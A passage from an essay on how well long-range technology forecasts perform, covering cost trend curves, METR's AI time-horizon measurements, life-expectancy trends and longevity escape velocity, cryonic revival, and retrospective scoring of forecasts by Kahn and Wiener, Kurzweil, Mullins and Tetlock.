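| 95% range, per watt | 7 cents to $1.29 | Under a hundredth of a cent to 55 cents |

A buyer could plan around the ten-year forecast, and Farmer and Lafond estimated only a roughly 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The top of the 50-year range is about 10,000 times the bottom, so a planner can learn little from it except that panels will probably be cheaper. The formula also sets no minimum price, although every panel needs some material that costs money.

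Even this wide range may be too narrow, because few technologies in the data had long enough records to test a 50-year forecast. The researchers also dropped 13 technologies whose data did not show clear improvement, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. This makes sense for studying how steadily improving technologies improve, but a forecaster at the start of a new technology doesn't know whether it will get cheaper, as solar panels did, or more expensive, as nuclear electricity did. Every technology in the database was already being made, so these tests can't show how often inventions that don't exist yet will arrive.

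### Curves against expert judgment

Forecasters can also ask experts what a technology will cost. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) scored experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, and forecasts from Moore's and Wright's laws, against actual costs in 2019. The ranges from the two laws contained the true cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the laws' central forecasts were closer to it.

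Both methods underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because governments and markets had pushed clean energy harder than before. But Farmer and Lafond had found that progress over long horizons was slightly slower than forecast. We therefore can't correct trend forecasts by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Experts may do better when asked about what they know. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much it must be customized for each site. Forecasters then look up how fast costs have fallen for technologies with similar ratings. In a check on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83–100% with actual costs. The method could help with a new technology that has no long record of its own, but experts still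 need a design to rate.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of model. *The structure of technological learning* examines equipment that makes hydrogen from water. A forecaster has to decide, for example, whether factories in one country benefit from production experience in another. Different reasonable choices produced substantially different forecasts, even with the same learning rate.

### A curve that doubles every few months

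AI provides a much faster test of extending trend curves. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, times skilled people on various tasks, mostly in software. A model's time horizon is how long people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and METR (2026) reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours.

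Two more years at that rate would multiply 27 hours by about 100, to 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would reach about 290 hours, or seven weeks. Ten years at the faster rate would give a task that takes a person about 150 million years, which nobody could time, and the measure would have become meaningless long before then.

Extending the older curve produces a large error within 20 months. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a doubling every seven months would have given about 7 hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the figure METR reported.

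Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who later joined METR, tried to allow for faster growth. As she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), the old trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and in January she raised her central guess to 24. Weeks later, METR estimated that a new model had reached about 12 hours. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but it led her to conclude that her forecast was much too low. Her January guess now looks quite good, though the comparison is rough because METR has since changed its tasks.

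Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. This is common with trend data, because an error that affects every point equally moves the curve up or down without changing its slope.

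However, equal proportional increases in the time tasks take people may not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the smooth past growth in AI time horizons came from progress through this easier range.

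It is also unclear how far the trend applies outside software. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and developers can use those checks in training. METR has begun testing models on work that needs more judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful.

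In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares time horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their staff do with AI. At 80% reliability, the horizons he calculated were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam estimated those horizons from other benchmark scores, which adds some error, but errors in timing people can't easily explain gaps this large. The gaps suggest that forecasters shouldn't assume an AI with a 27-hour horizon can do any 27-hour job.

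We can't tell from any of this, or from the curve itself, whether the doubling will last. The curve could become steeper if AI speeds up AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) cites METR's estimate that progress at the AI company Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The curve could also flatten if developers run short of computing power or of tasks that a computer can check. An exponential, a steeper curve and an S-curve with a distant ceiling could all fit the points measured so far. To choose between them, forecasters need evidence about what is causing the growth, such as how much of the recent speed came from spending that companies can't keep multiplying.

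### Life expectancy: a straight line in dispute

Medicine has data going back much further. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that the highest national life expectancy had risen by about three months per year for 160 years. Experts had repeatedly said that it was near its ceiling, but it kept rising past the limits they named.

This trend is a straight line rather than an exponential, so errors in the rate grow much more slowly. According to Discover's *Staying Alive*, Vaupel calculated that if the pace continued, the average lifespan in industrialized countries would reach 122.5 years in 2150. At half that pace it would be about 104, so the forecast would be off by about 18 years.

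The demographer S. Jay Olshansky thinks the rise in life expectancy is already slowing. In 1990 he predicted that the average was "highly unlikely" to exceed 85. In 2024 he and his colleagues revisited the question with data on deaths from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the eight countries where people live longest. Scientific American's *Human Longevity May Have Reached its Upper Limit* reports that gains had slowed almost everywhere except South Korea and Hong Kong. Even in Hong Kong, only 12.8% of girls and 4.4% of boys born in 2019 were expected to reach 100. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues grouped people by year of birth and also forecast slower gains, largely because rich countries have few childhood deaths left to prevent.

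Olshansky's team also calculated that if life expectancy had kept rising at its 20th-century pace, about 6% of Japanese women would live to 150.

The two sides measure somewhat different things, since Oeppen and Vaupel follow whichever country has the highest life expectancy and Olshansky mostly follows the same countries over time. But a historical reassessment, *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, casts doubt on the line itself. It finds that record life expectancy rose faster while doctors and public health workers were defeating infectious disease, and more slowly when the gains came from treating heart disease. The long line was therefore a succession of different kinds of progress. Continuing it requires another large source of gains, and the obvious candidate is slowing aging.

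In *Escape Velocity* (2004), the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey argues that a first anti-aging treatment might add about 20 years of life, which would give researchers 20 years to develop a better one, and so on. If treatments improve fast enough, each one would keep people alive until the next. Supporters call this longevity escape velocity. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for around 2030, and de Grey has more recently given it a 50% chance by 2036.

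A little arithmetic shows how much faster medicine would have to improve. Suppose a person has 20 years left to live, and medicine adds g years to that every year while the person uses up one. They will live for another

20 / (1 − g) years

They live for about 27 years if g is 0.25 and for 200 years if g is 0.9. Once g reaches 1, their remaining years never run out. On the record line, g is about 0.25, but that figure is for newborns, and much of their gain came from safer childhoods. Extending the existing trend therefore never leads to escape velocity. Medicine would have to improve at least four times as fast, and the gains would have to go to old people.

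Defenders reply that past trends are the wrong evidence. Blagosklonny (2021), in *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans*, points out that treatments against aging extend maximum lifespan in animals but are not yet used in humans. Population data therefore can't show what they would do in humans. Olshansky's team partly agrees, calling radical life extension implausible this century "unless the processes of biological aging can be markedly slowed" (quoted in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, 2024). So both sides agree that ordinary medical progress won't be enough. They disagree about whether effective treatments for aging will arrive soon, and the evidence for that has to come from trials of those treatments.

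This prediction is at least easy to monitor. If escape velocity arrived, official statistics would show 71-year-olds with more expected years left than 70-year-olds had the year before.

### Why revival has no curve

Cryonic revival has no measure comparable to life expectancy, because nobody can tell how close a stored person is to being revived. The number of people revived is zero for every year on record, and exponential growth from zero stays at zero. Wright's law doesn't help either, because it extrapolates from the total number of units made, which is also zero for revivals.

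Forecasters can extend trend curves for some things revival might use, such as energy. The cost of the energy that Merkle estimates is needed to repair a brain would have to fall 2,800-fold from its 1994 level to reach the price he expects. If electricity became cheaper as fast as solar panels have, at about 10% a year, that would take roughly 80 years. This is probably optimistic, because the price of solar electricity has fallen more slowly than the price of panels. The error is also large, since over 80 years the corrected formula gives a standard deviation of about a factor of 30 either way. Even knowing the exact date would help little in predicting revival, because energy is not the main obstacle.

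The amount of brain tissue that works again after vitrification would be a more relevant measure. A human brain is about 3,000 times heavier than a mouse brain, so going from one to the other takes between 11 and 12 doublings. If the amount doubled every two years, laboratories would reach a whole human brain in about 23 years, and if it doubled every five years they would need about 58. Nobody can say which rate is more realistic, because the mouse result dates from 2026 and there is no series of earlier successes to estimate a rate from.

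*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examines *MIT Technology Review*'s poor record of predicting breakthroughs. It suggests that forecasters watch technologies that are already improving measurably rather than start from promising science. Cryonic revival is still at the stage of promising science, so this advice gives no reason to expect it soon.

Researchers could start collecting the data a forecast would need by reporting each year the largest brain that recovered its function, the share of connections they could trace after a given delay, and how accurately anyone could read a simple memory from preserved tissue. Farmer and Lafond's formula requires at least four yearly changes because it divides by m − 3, where m is the number of changes. With only four, the expected squared error of a ten-year forecast, relative to the yearly shocks, would be more than seven times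 as large as with the 33 available for solar panels.

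## Old technology forecasts scored after the fact

Trend curves exist only for technologies that somebody already measures. To learn how well people foresee other technologies, researchers collect predictions from old books and reports, decide what each one meant, and check whether it came true. This takes months instead of decades because the predicted dates have already passed. But the researchers have to make many judgments, and the success rates they report for long-range forecasts range from 14% to 76%.

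An early study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), compares predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half of the predictions had come true or were coming true. Experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked a panel to grade the list. Fewer than half of the forecasts had come true in time. The success rate was about 80% in computing and communication and no higher than 50% in any other field.

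In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) reports that eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?", as in "What were they thinking?"). A 2 meant a good prediction that had come true, and a 3 meant that the predicted development hadn't happened yet. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% met that standard.

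Under this rule, a forecast that got a 2 from seven judges and a 3 from one failed with an average of 2.125, even though nearly everyone agreed that it had come true. If four judges gave a forecast a 1 and four gave it a 3, it averaged 2 and passed, although half of them thought it hadn't happened. Muehlhauser notes that averaging such ratings is technically improper, but he guesses that it made little difference overall. He found the method reasonable enough not to regrade the list himself.

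The judges gave their best ratings to forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. The four worst-rated forecasts were nuclear explosives for mining and similar work, inexpensive missile defense, human hibernation for hours or days, and human hibernation for months or years.

Hibernation is the closest of these to cryonic revival, and it should be much easier, because the patient would be alive and doctors could choose when to start. Its failure to arrive by 2000 counts against the dated forecast, but not against the claim that people will hibernate someday. When Albright's panel was at work, doctors were testing whether cooling people by a few degrees for about a day after a cardiac arrest would protect their brains. The forecast's wording was loose enough that a generous judge might have called that brief hibernation.

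Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that some responsible person would argue each innovation had "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. On a mild reading that Muehlhauser considers, "a great likelihood" means a chance between 65% and 90%, so at least 58 of the 100 should have come true. He thinks they meant something stronger, because they would have bet on a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Those odds correspond to probabilities of 17% to 83%, so they must have put the first 100 above 83%.

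If we assign 90% to every forecast on the main list and count 45 as correct, the Brier score is

(0.45 × 0.01) + (0.55 × 0.81) = 0.45

Assigning a 50% chance to every forecast would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener may still have known a lot about which innovations were coming, but a reader who took their confidence literally would have scored worse than that.

### How strict the rules are

The highest success rate, an average of 76%, comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). The paper covers 81 forecasts about 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts within their expertise and gave partial credit to those that were partly right.

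Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 87%, against 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Forecasts about information also did best in Albright's study. Albright suggests that the computing forecasts of 1967 did well because steady trends in capability and cost were already visible.

Kott and Perconti graded forecasts fairly leniently. They counted a forecast as entirely true if, by 2020, any technologically developed country had tested a finished system, used one experimentally or offered one for sale. They also left out statements too vague to grade. Some of the remaining forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted that aircraft and ground vehicles would not carry laser weapons, while two others predicted a laser on a combat aircraft that could destroy other aircraft, so at least one of these forecasts was likely to be right.

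They also removed the forecasters' caveats. If a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 given enough progress in some field, they graded it as a prediction that the technology would be available by 2020. Cautious forecasters were therefore marked wrong for failures they had allowed for and given full credit for successes they had only called possible.

Kott and Perconti (2025) have since summarized their work in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* for NATO's Defense College. They put the accuracy at 76% or better, "depending on how an accurate forecast is defined". It was 89% by their loosest definition, which requires only that the forecast pointed toward research that still looks promising.

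The lowest figure, 14%, comes from a stricter test. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened close to its predicted date, allowing an error of 30% of the forecast horizon in either direction. A prediction made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. Kott and Perconti report that 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did.

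Fye's team examined nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts from quantitative methods came closest to the right date, but the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened at some point. The team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. If that is right, it gives some support to expert opinion about whether a technology is possible, but not to the dates that experts attach to it.

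### Sixteen reports and a moving window

Open Philanthropy commissioned a follow-up limited to forecasts at least ten years ahead. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) covers 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, on subjects from spaceflight to population. The reports contained 761 forecasts clear enough to assess, and the analysts could check 435 of them. Under the same 30% rule, 152 of those 435 forecasts (35%) succeeded.

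| Method | Forecasts checked | Succeeded | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantitative trends | 80 | 48% | 3 |
| Qualitative trends | 37 | 41% | 1 |
| Computer and other models | 109 | 38% | 5 |
| Scenarios and games | 133 | 30% | 4 |
| Expert judgment | 61 | 16% | 1 |

(The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.)

Forecasts based on trend analysis were much more accurate than those based on expert judgment, but this is weaker evidence for trend analysis than the number of forecasts suggests. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, and many of the trend forecasts were United Nations population projections. The difference may be due to the subjects being forecast, or to one report that happened to be inaccurate, rather than to the methods.

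Mullins also concludes that every method did better than a random guess, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The figures support this for trends, models and scenarios, but not for expert judgment, which succeeded less often than the guess. The statistical test checked whether each method was worse than guessing, and a lack of evidence for that doesn't show that the method was better.

Unlike Fye's team, Mullins found that success rates did not fall at longer horizons. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, and forecasts of more than 20 years succeeded 36% of the time. However, the allowance for error grows with the horizon, from a seven-year window for a ten-year forecast to a 19-year window for a 30-year forecast. Mullins's calculation for random guessing treats the event as equally likely to happen in any of 59 years, so a guess would succeed about 12% of the time (7/59)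 at ten years and 32% (19/59) at thirty. By that standard, the ten-year forecasts did almost three times as well as guessing, but the longest ones did only slightly better.

Mullins also concludes that long-range forecasts are as likely to be too early as too late, but this leaves out the most important failures. An error in years can be calculated only for an event that has happened, and 187 of the 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis had no date to compare. A similar analysis of revival forecasts, done in 2200, would omit every forecast of a revival that still hadn't happened, even if its deadline had passed.

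### Kurzweil's 86%

The most disputed record is that of Ray Kurzweil, who predicts longevity escape velocity by extending rapid trends. He counted 127 of 147 predictions as correct, or 86%. *Assessing Kurzweil* compares his self-assessment with the grades outsiders gave his predictions for 2009. The harshest group judged 30% true and 57% false, and the essay concludes that he can't claim an accuracy above 50%. It still calls him "an acceptable prognosticator", since many of his predictions were too specific to come true by luck half the time.

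His predictions for 2019 did worse. According to Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, outside assessors judged 52% of them false, and the false and weakly false verdicts together outnumbered the favorable ones by almost three to one.

Much of the disagreement is about predictions that came partly true. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. A lenient grader would give him credit because small computers were in use, while a strict grader would mark the prediction false because three of the four sizes were missing. Strict grading is closer to what an investor or a patient needs, because people who act on a prediction rely on its details.

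A success rate also depends on how many safe predictions are on the list. Kurzweil correctly predicted that there would be no global economic collapse by 2019, but this isn't evidence for his theory of accelerating technology. Correct predictions of that kind shouldn't make anyone more confident in his bolder ones.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, takes a more favorable view of futurists in general. He asked the research group Arb to score the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they were famous for their stories rather than for predicting the future correctly. Nearly all of the predictions were about a time at least 30 years ahead.

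| Author | Right | Wrong | Unclear or near miss | Share right, ignoring unclear | Share right, counting unclear as wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky uses the first of these percentages. The second is a lower limit because some of the unclear predictions may have been right, though near misses still count as wrong.

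He considers Asimov's record impressive because many of the predictions weren't obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 people would use a telephone's screen to study documents and read passages from books. He also expected transparent cubes that showed three-dimensional television. Heinlein did badly, with one right and 16 wrong among the predictions that Arb rated as difficult.

Karnofsky's choice of writers reduces but doesn't remove the risk of picking people for their successes. Newspapers celebrated Asimov's 1964 predictions in 2014, and Clarke is well known for foreseeing communications satellites. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb generally assigned them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones. Only 25 of the 458 predictions were difficult, concerned what technology could do and had a definite date. Of those, 11 were right, seven wrong and seven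 unclear.

Karnofsky usefully distinguishes overconfidence from a lack of foresight. He thinks people often get 40–50% of interesting predictions right but look foolish because they presented them as near certainties. The results for Kahn and Wiener fit this well. Karnofsky also argues that forecasts of advanced AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual remarks, because researchers have put far more work into them. That is plausible, but his comparison can't test it because it includes no careful forecasts.

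### Why the scores say so little

Muehlhauser also worked at Open Philanthropy, which makes grants whose results may take decades to appear. He looked for evidence of how much it should rely on long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019), he concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from old forecasts, including those in the study Open Philanthropy had paid for.

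The most basic problem is vague wording. Compare two of the forecasts that Mullins's analysts collected:

- From 1972: the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air will reach 380 parts per million by 2000.
- From 1964: "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases will be available in 2000.

Anyone can check the first forecast. It was wrong as written, because the concentration was about 370 in 2000 and did not reach 380 until around 2005. It would still pass Mullins's test, which allows about eight years either way on a 28-year forecast.

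The second forecast could mean one vaccine against all such diseases, which nobody has made. It could also mean a single vaccine against several diseases, or widespread vaccination against several common ones, but both existed before 1964. So the forecast is either false or was already true when its authors made it. Mullins's analysts noticed this problem and assumed they were probably misreading the forecast.

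To grade such statements consistently, the analysts wrote a dictionary. "Several" meant four to ten, "soon" meant within five years, and "substantial" growth meant more than 30%. They treated "likely" and "probably" as equivalent to "will", so a forecaster who was 65% sure was graded the same as one who was 99% sure. Most forecasters never stated a probability, so nobody can work out their calibration.

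Even a precise forecast may be hard to check. In 1980, forecasters predicted that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000. Analysts who later checked this forecast found no count for 2000 and had to estimate one from other years, and sources can differ on a city's boundaries. Other forecasts were about Yugoslavia or the Soviet Union, which no longer exist.

A success rate is also hard to interpret without a baseline. A rate of 40% would be excellent for surprising inventions but terrible for minor improvements, so we need to know how a simple method would have done on the same questions. We can work this out for only a few forecasts, including the one for carbon dioxide. Between 1959 and 1972 the concentration rose from about 316 to 327 parts per million. A straight line through those figures reaches about 352 in 2000, which is 18 too low. The published forecast was closer,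 at 10 too high. We have no such baseline for "human hibernation", because there was no trend to extend and nobody surveyed doctors in 1967 about what they expected.

Muehlhauser also doubts that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. He found no sign that the people who made or funded even the most prominent studies ever checked whether the forecasts were right. *The Year 2000* made Kahn the leading figure in futurology more than thirty years before anyone could score its forecasts.

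### Forecasts that never get a score

All of these studies use predictions that were published and preserved. Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's reports partly for their analytical rigor, so those reports are probably better than average. We know even less about private forecasts, such as those of companies that closed when their predictions failed.

More forecasts drop out during scoring. Mullins's team couldn't check 326 of the 761 forecasts it considered assessable. If all 326 failed, the true success rate was 20%, and if they all succeeded, it was 63%. Neither extreme is likely, but the reported 35% holds for the full set only if the unchecked forecasts succeeded about as often as the checked ones.

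The studies also leave out technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti think this may limit their work far more than the difficulty of grading predictions. They consider missing a technology just as serious as wrongly predicting one, because an enemy may surprise a country with a weapon that the country failed to foresee. A forecaster could make a few safe predictions, miss everything important, and still get a perfect score.

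The record for medicine is especially thin. Albright grouped the medical forecasts from *The Year 2000* under "Health and Humans", one of the categories in which 50% or fewer were correct. Kott and Perconti describe a more encouraging case. Forecasters in 1981 considered 18 possible developments in mental health care, and thirty years later they had been right about 13. Guessing by coin toss would do at least that well about 5% of the time. But half of those forecasts said that something would not happen, and changes in how a health service treats people differ from new abilities to repair the body.

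Predictions of dramatic cures have a worse reputation, although none of these studies counted them separately. Heinlein predicted that medicine would conquer cancer, the common cold and tooth decay, but wrote elsewhere that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the cold. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted longevity escape velocity within ten years. It didn't arrive, and he later moved the date to around 2030.

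We can't use the 35% or 45% from these studies as a base rate for revival. Kahn and Wiener listed innovations they thought very likely within 33 years, many of which extended machines that already worked. Supporters of cryonics usually expect revival much later, and it depends on abilities nobody has demonstrated. Brain repair also belongs with the physical technologies that forecasters have found harder to predict. Emulation would rely partly on computing, which they have predicted better, but it would also need biological knowledge that faster computers alone don't supply.

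A medical forecast that later researchers can grade specifies what would make it true. "Brain preservation will be reversible by 2045" has the same faults as "general immunization", because it doesn't say which brains or how much has to work afterwards. A stranger could check this version in 2046: "There is a 30% chance that by the end of 2045 two independent laboratories will have vitrified whole rabbit brains, rewarmed them and recorded normal strengthening of synapses in most of them."

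## Forecasts recorded in advance and scored decades later

Researchers can score a forecast written that way without guessing what its author meant. If forecasters also state probabilities and all answer the same questions, researchers can calculate their calibration and Brier scores, compare groups, and check whether anybody beat a simple rule. A fixed list of questions also keeps the failures, including dull questions on which nothing happened and which an author might not have thought worth printing in a book.

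Forecasts recorded in advance and scored decades later are rare, mainly because few people have a reason to make such records. A researcher who starts a 25-year study spends most of a career waiting for the result, and forecasters gain little now from being proved right decades later. Many researchers also doubted that such forecasts would show any skill.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

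The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a large study of political experts in the 1980s and 1990s. Most of its forecasts came due within five years, but in 1988 and 1997 he also asked some people to forecast 10 and 25 years ahead. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues published the scores the next year in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They thank Muehlhauser, who had found little to learn from older forecasts, for prodding them to do it.

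Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates for nuclear weapons, nearly all of them countries. Participants estimated the chance that each candidate would officially declare itself a nuclear power, backed by a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible border changes through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock's team left out countries such as Iceland, where the answer was too obvious.

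People counted as experts on the spread of nuclear weapons if they said the subject was a substantial part of their professional work. Four people met this standard in 1988 and 11 in 1997, when nine also counted as experts on borders. The rest were well-educated generalists.

Three countries on the lists became declared nuclear powers. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006. Nine of the 40 possible border changes happened, including the division of Sudan and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

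| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: non-experts | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: non-experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score a forecaster would get by assigning every question the frequency at which such events actually occurred. This is a demanding comparison because nobody could have known those frequencies in advance. Experts on nuclear weapons still beat the base rate at 10 and 25 years. Over all three horizons they averaged 0.034, against 0.057 for non-experts. On borders, experts averaged 0.097 and non-experts 0.092, a difference that was not statistically significant.

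The nuclear experts outperformed non-experts because they were better at distinguishing the countries that would declare themselves nuclear powers from the candidates that wouldn't. In their 25-year forecasts, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that did and 9% to those that didn't, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%. When experts put the chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Experts and non-experts were about equally well calibrated.

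In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to commentators, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues largely accept the political scientist Daniel Treisman's argument that expertise helps most when events have fairly regular causes that aren't obvious to everybody. A country needs certain materials, skills and motives to build a nuclear weapon, and an expert can check for each. But borders change for many reasons, and no specialist knows the local politics of Sudan, Quebec and the Caucasus equally well.

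### What the result can support

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge the study's flaws. They had few participants and crude measures of expertise. Participants spent only about a minute on each country. They had to choose probabilities from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and were instructed to round very small chances down to zero. As a result, 65% of answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a "sporting chance", and concede that they asked easy questions about a placid period of history.

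The forecasts also cover fewer separate events than their number suggests. The researchers' main test compared experts with non-experts on 126 combinations of country and horizon, but the same countries appear several times. The published averages imply that about half of the experts' advantage at 25 years came from India, Pakistan and North Korea.

The experts' lead could also have depended on one close call, whether Iran became a declared nuclear power within 25 years. On average, experts gave this a 52% chance, slightly more than non-experts did. When the researchers rescored the forecasts as if Iran had succeeded, the experts still did better. They also did better, though by a smaller margin, when the researchers imagined an arms race that spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. The experts' lead is therefore less likely to have come from one lucky outcome, although the rescoring can't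 show how they would do in another quarter-century.

The study refutes the claim that nobody can forecast anything 25 years ahead. It gives much weaker support to forecasts of inventions, because several countries had already built nuclear weapons by 1988, and experts could list the steps involved and ask which countries were taking them. Forecasting cryonic revival is more like forecasting the first atomic bomb before anyone had discovered nuclear fission. Nobody has revived a preserved person, so experts can't compare today's laboratories with earlier ones that succeeded.

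Slow change also helped the forecasters, because a person who expects most borders to stay where they are will usually be right and can concentrate on the exceptions.

### Adding up risk over many years

The same data show how people handle chances that build up over time. If an event has a chance f of happening in each period, and the periods are independent, then

chance of at least one in T periods = 1 − (1 − f)^T

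A 1% chance each year becomes a 63% chance over a century. A forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance in five years should give it 41% in 25 years if the risk stays constant. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their estimates by less than a constant risk implies. The nuclear experts' estimates came closest to it.

We can't apply the formula directly to inventions, since the chance of one arriving probably changes from year to year. The chance of a revival next year is practically zero, but it might be much higher in the years after somebody first repaired a whole vitrified brain. Forecasters who give probabilities for several dates should explain what they expect to change between those dates.

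Some of Tetlock's forecasts are still open. In 1997 he also asked for the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years:

| Average forecast of nuclear use | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts on nuclear weapons | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Non-experts | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No country had used one by 2022, so the experts have the better scores. But if a nuclear war had broken out before then, the experts would have done worse than everybody else. Their record also doesn't help us judge the forecasts for later dates, on which the two groups nearly agree.

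The researchers suggest using a logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophes. When an event happens, the penalty is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave it. A forecaster who said 10% gets a penalty of 2.3, and one who said 0.1% gets 6.9. Their Brier scores would be 0.81 and almost 1.00, so the Brier score adds little penalty for the second forecaster's much greater confidence.

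### Bets on reputation

Tetlock's team expected both sides to explain away the results. Skeptics could call the nuclear forecasts a fluke, and believers in long-range forecasting could blame the border forecasts on poor working conditions. The team therefore proposes that the two sides design the next study together and make reputational bets, in which each side publishes beforehand what it expects and how far each possible result would change its mind.

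One of their example bets is about effect size, here the average gap between experts' and non-experts' scores divided by how much that gap varies from question to question. For forecasts beyond five years, skeptics predict an effect size of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and believers predict 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.15. For comparison, the effect size for nuclear weapons was 0.40.

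If both predictions are bell curves, a new result of 0.40 would be about 800 times as probable under the believers' prediction as under the skeptics'. A result of zero would favor the skeptics, but only by a factor of about 3.6, because the believers predicted a wide range. A result of 0.10 would hardly favor either side. Working this out before the study makes it harder for the losing side to claim afterwards that it had expected the result.

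Reviewers would then fill in "Lakatosian scorecards", named after Imre Lakatos, the philosopher who distinguished progressive research programs from degenerating ones. They would grade each side on Threat Deflection (how forcefully it dismisses unwelcome findings) and Generativity (how far it produces new hypotheses that could fail). A side that breaks its bet without offering a testable reason would get a failing grade.

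This would suit the dispute over cryonics. Supporters and critics could agree to test whether a trained animal's memory can be read from its preserved brain, and each side could publish its estimate of the probability of success. The grades would still depend on the reviewers' judgment. Tetlock's team admits that one reviewer may see a bold hypothesis where another sees a fishing expedition, but thinks the worst offenders would stand out.

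### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

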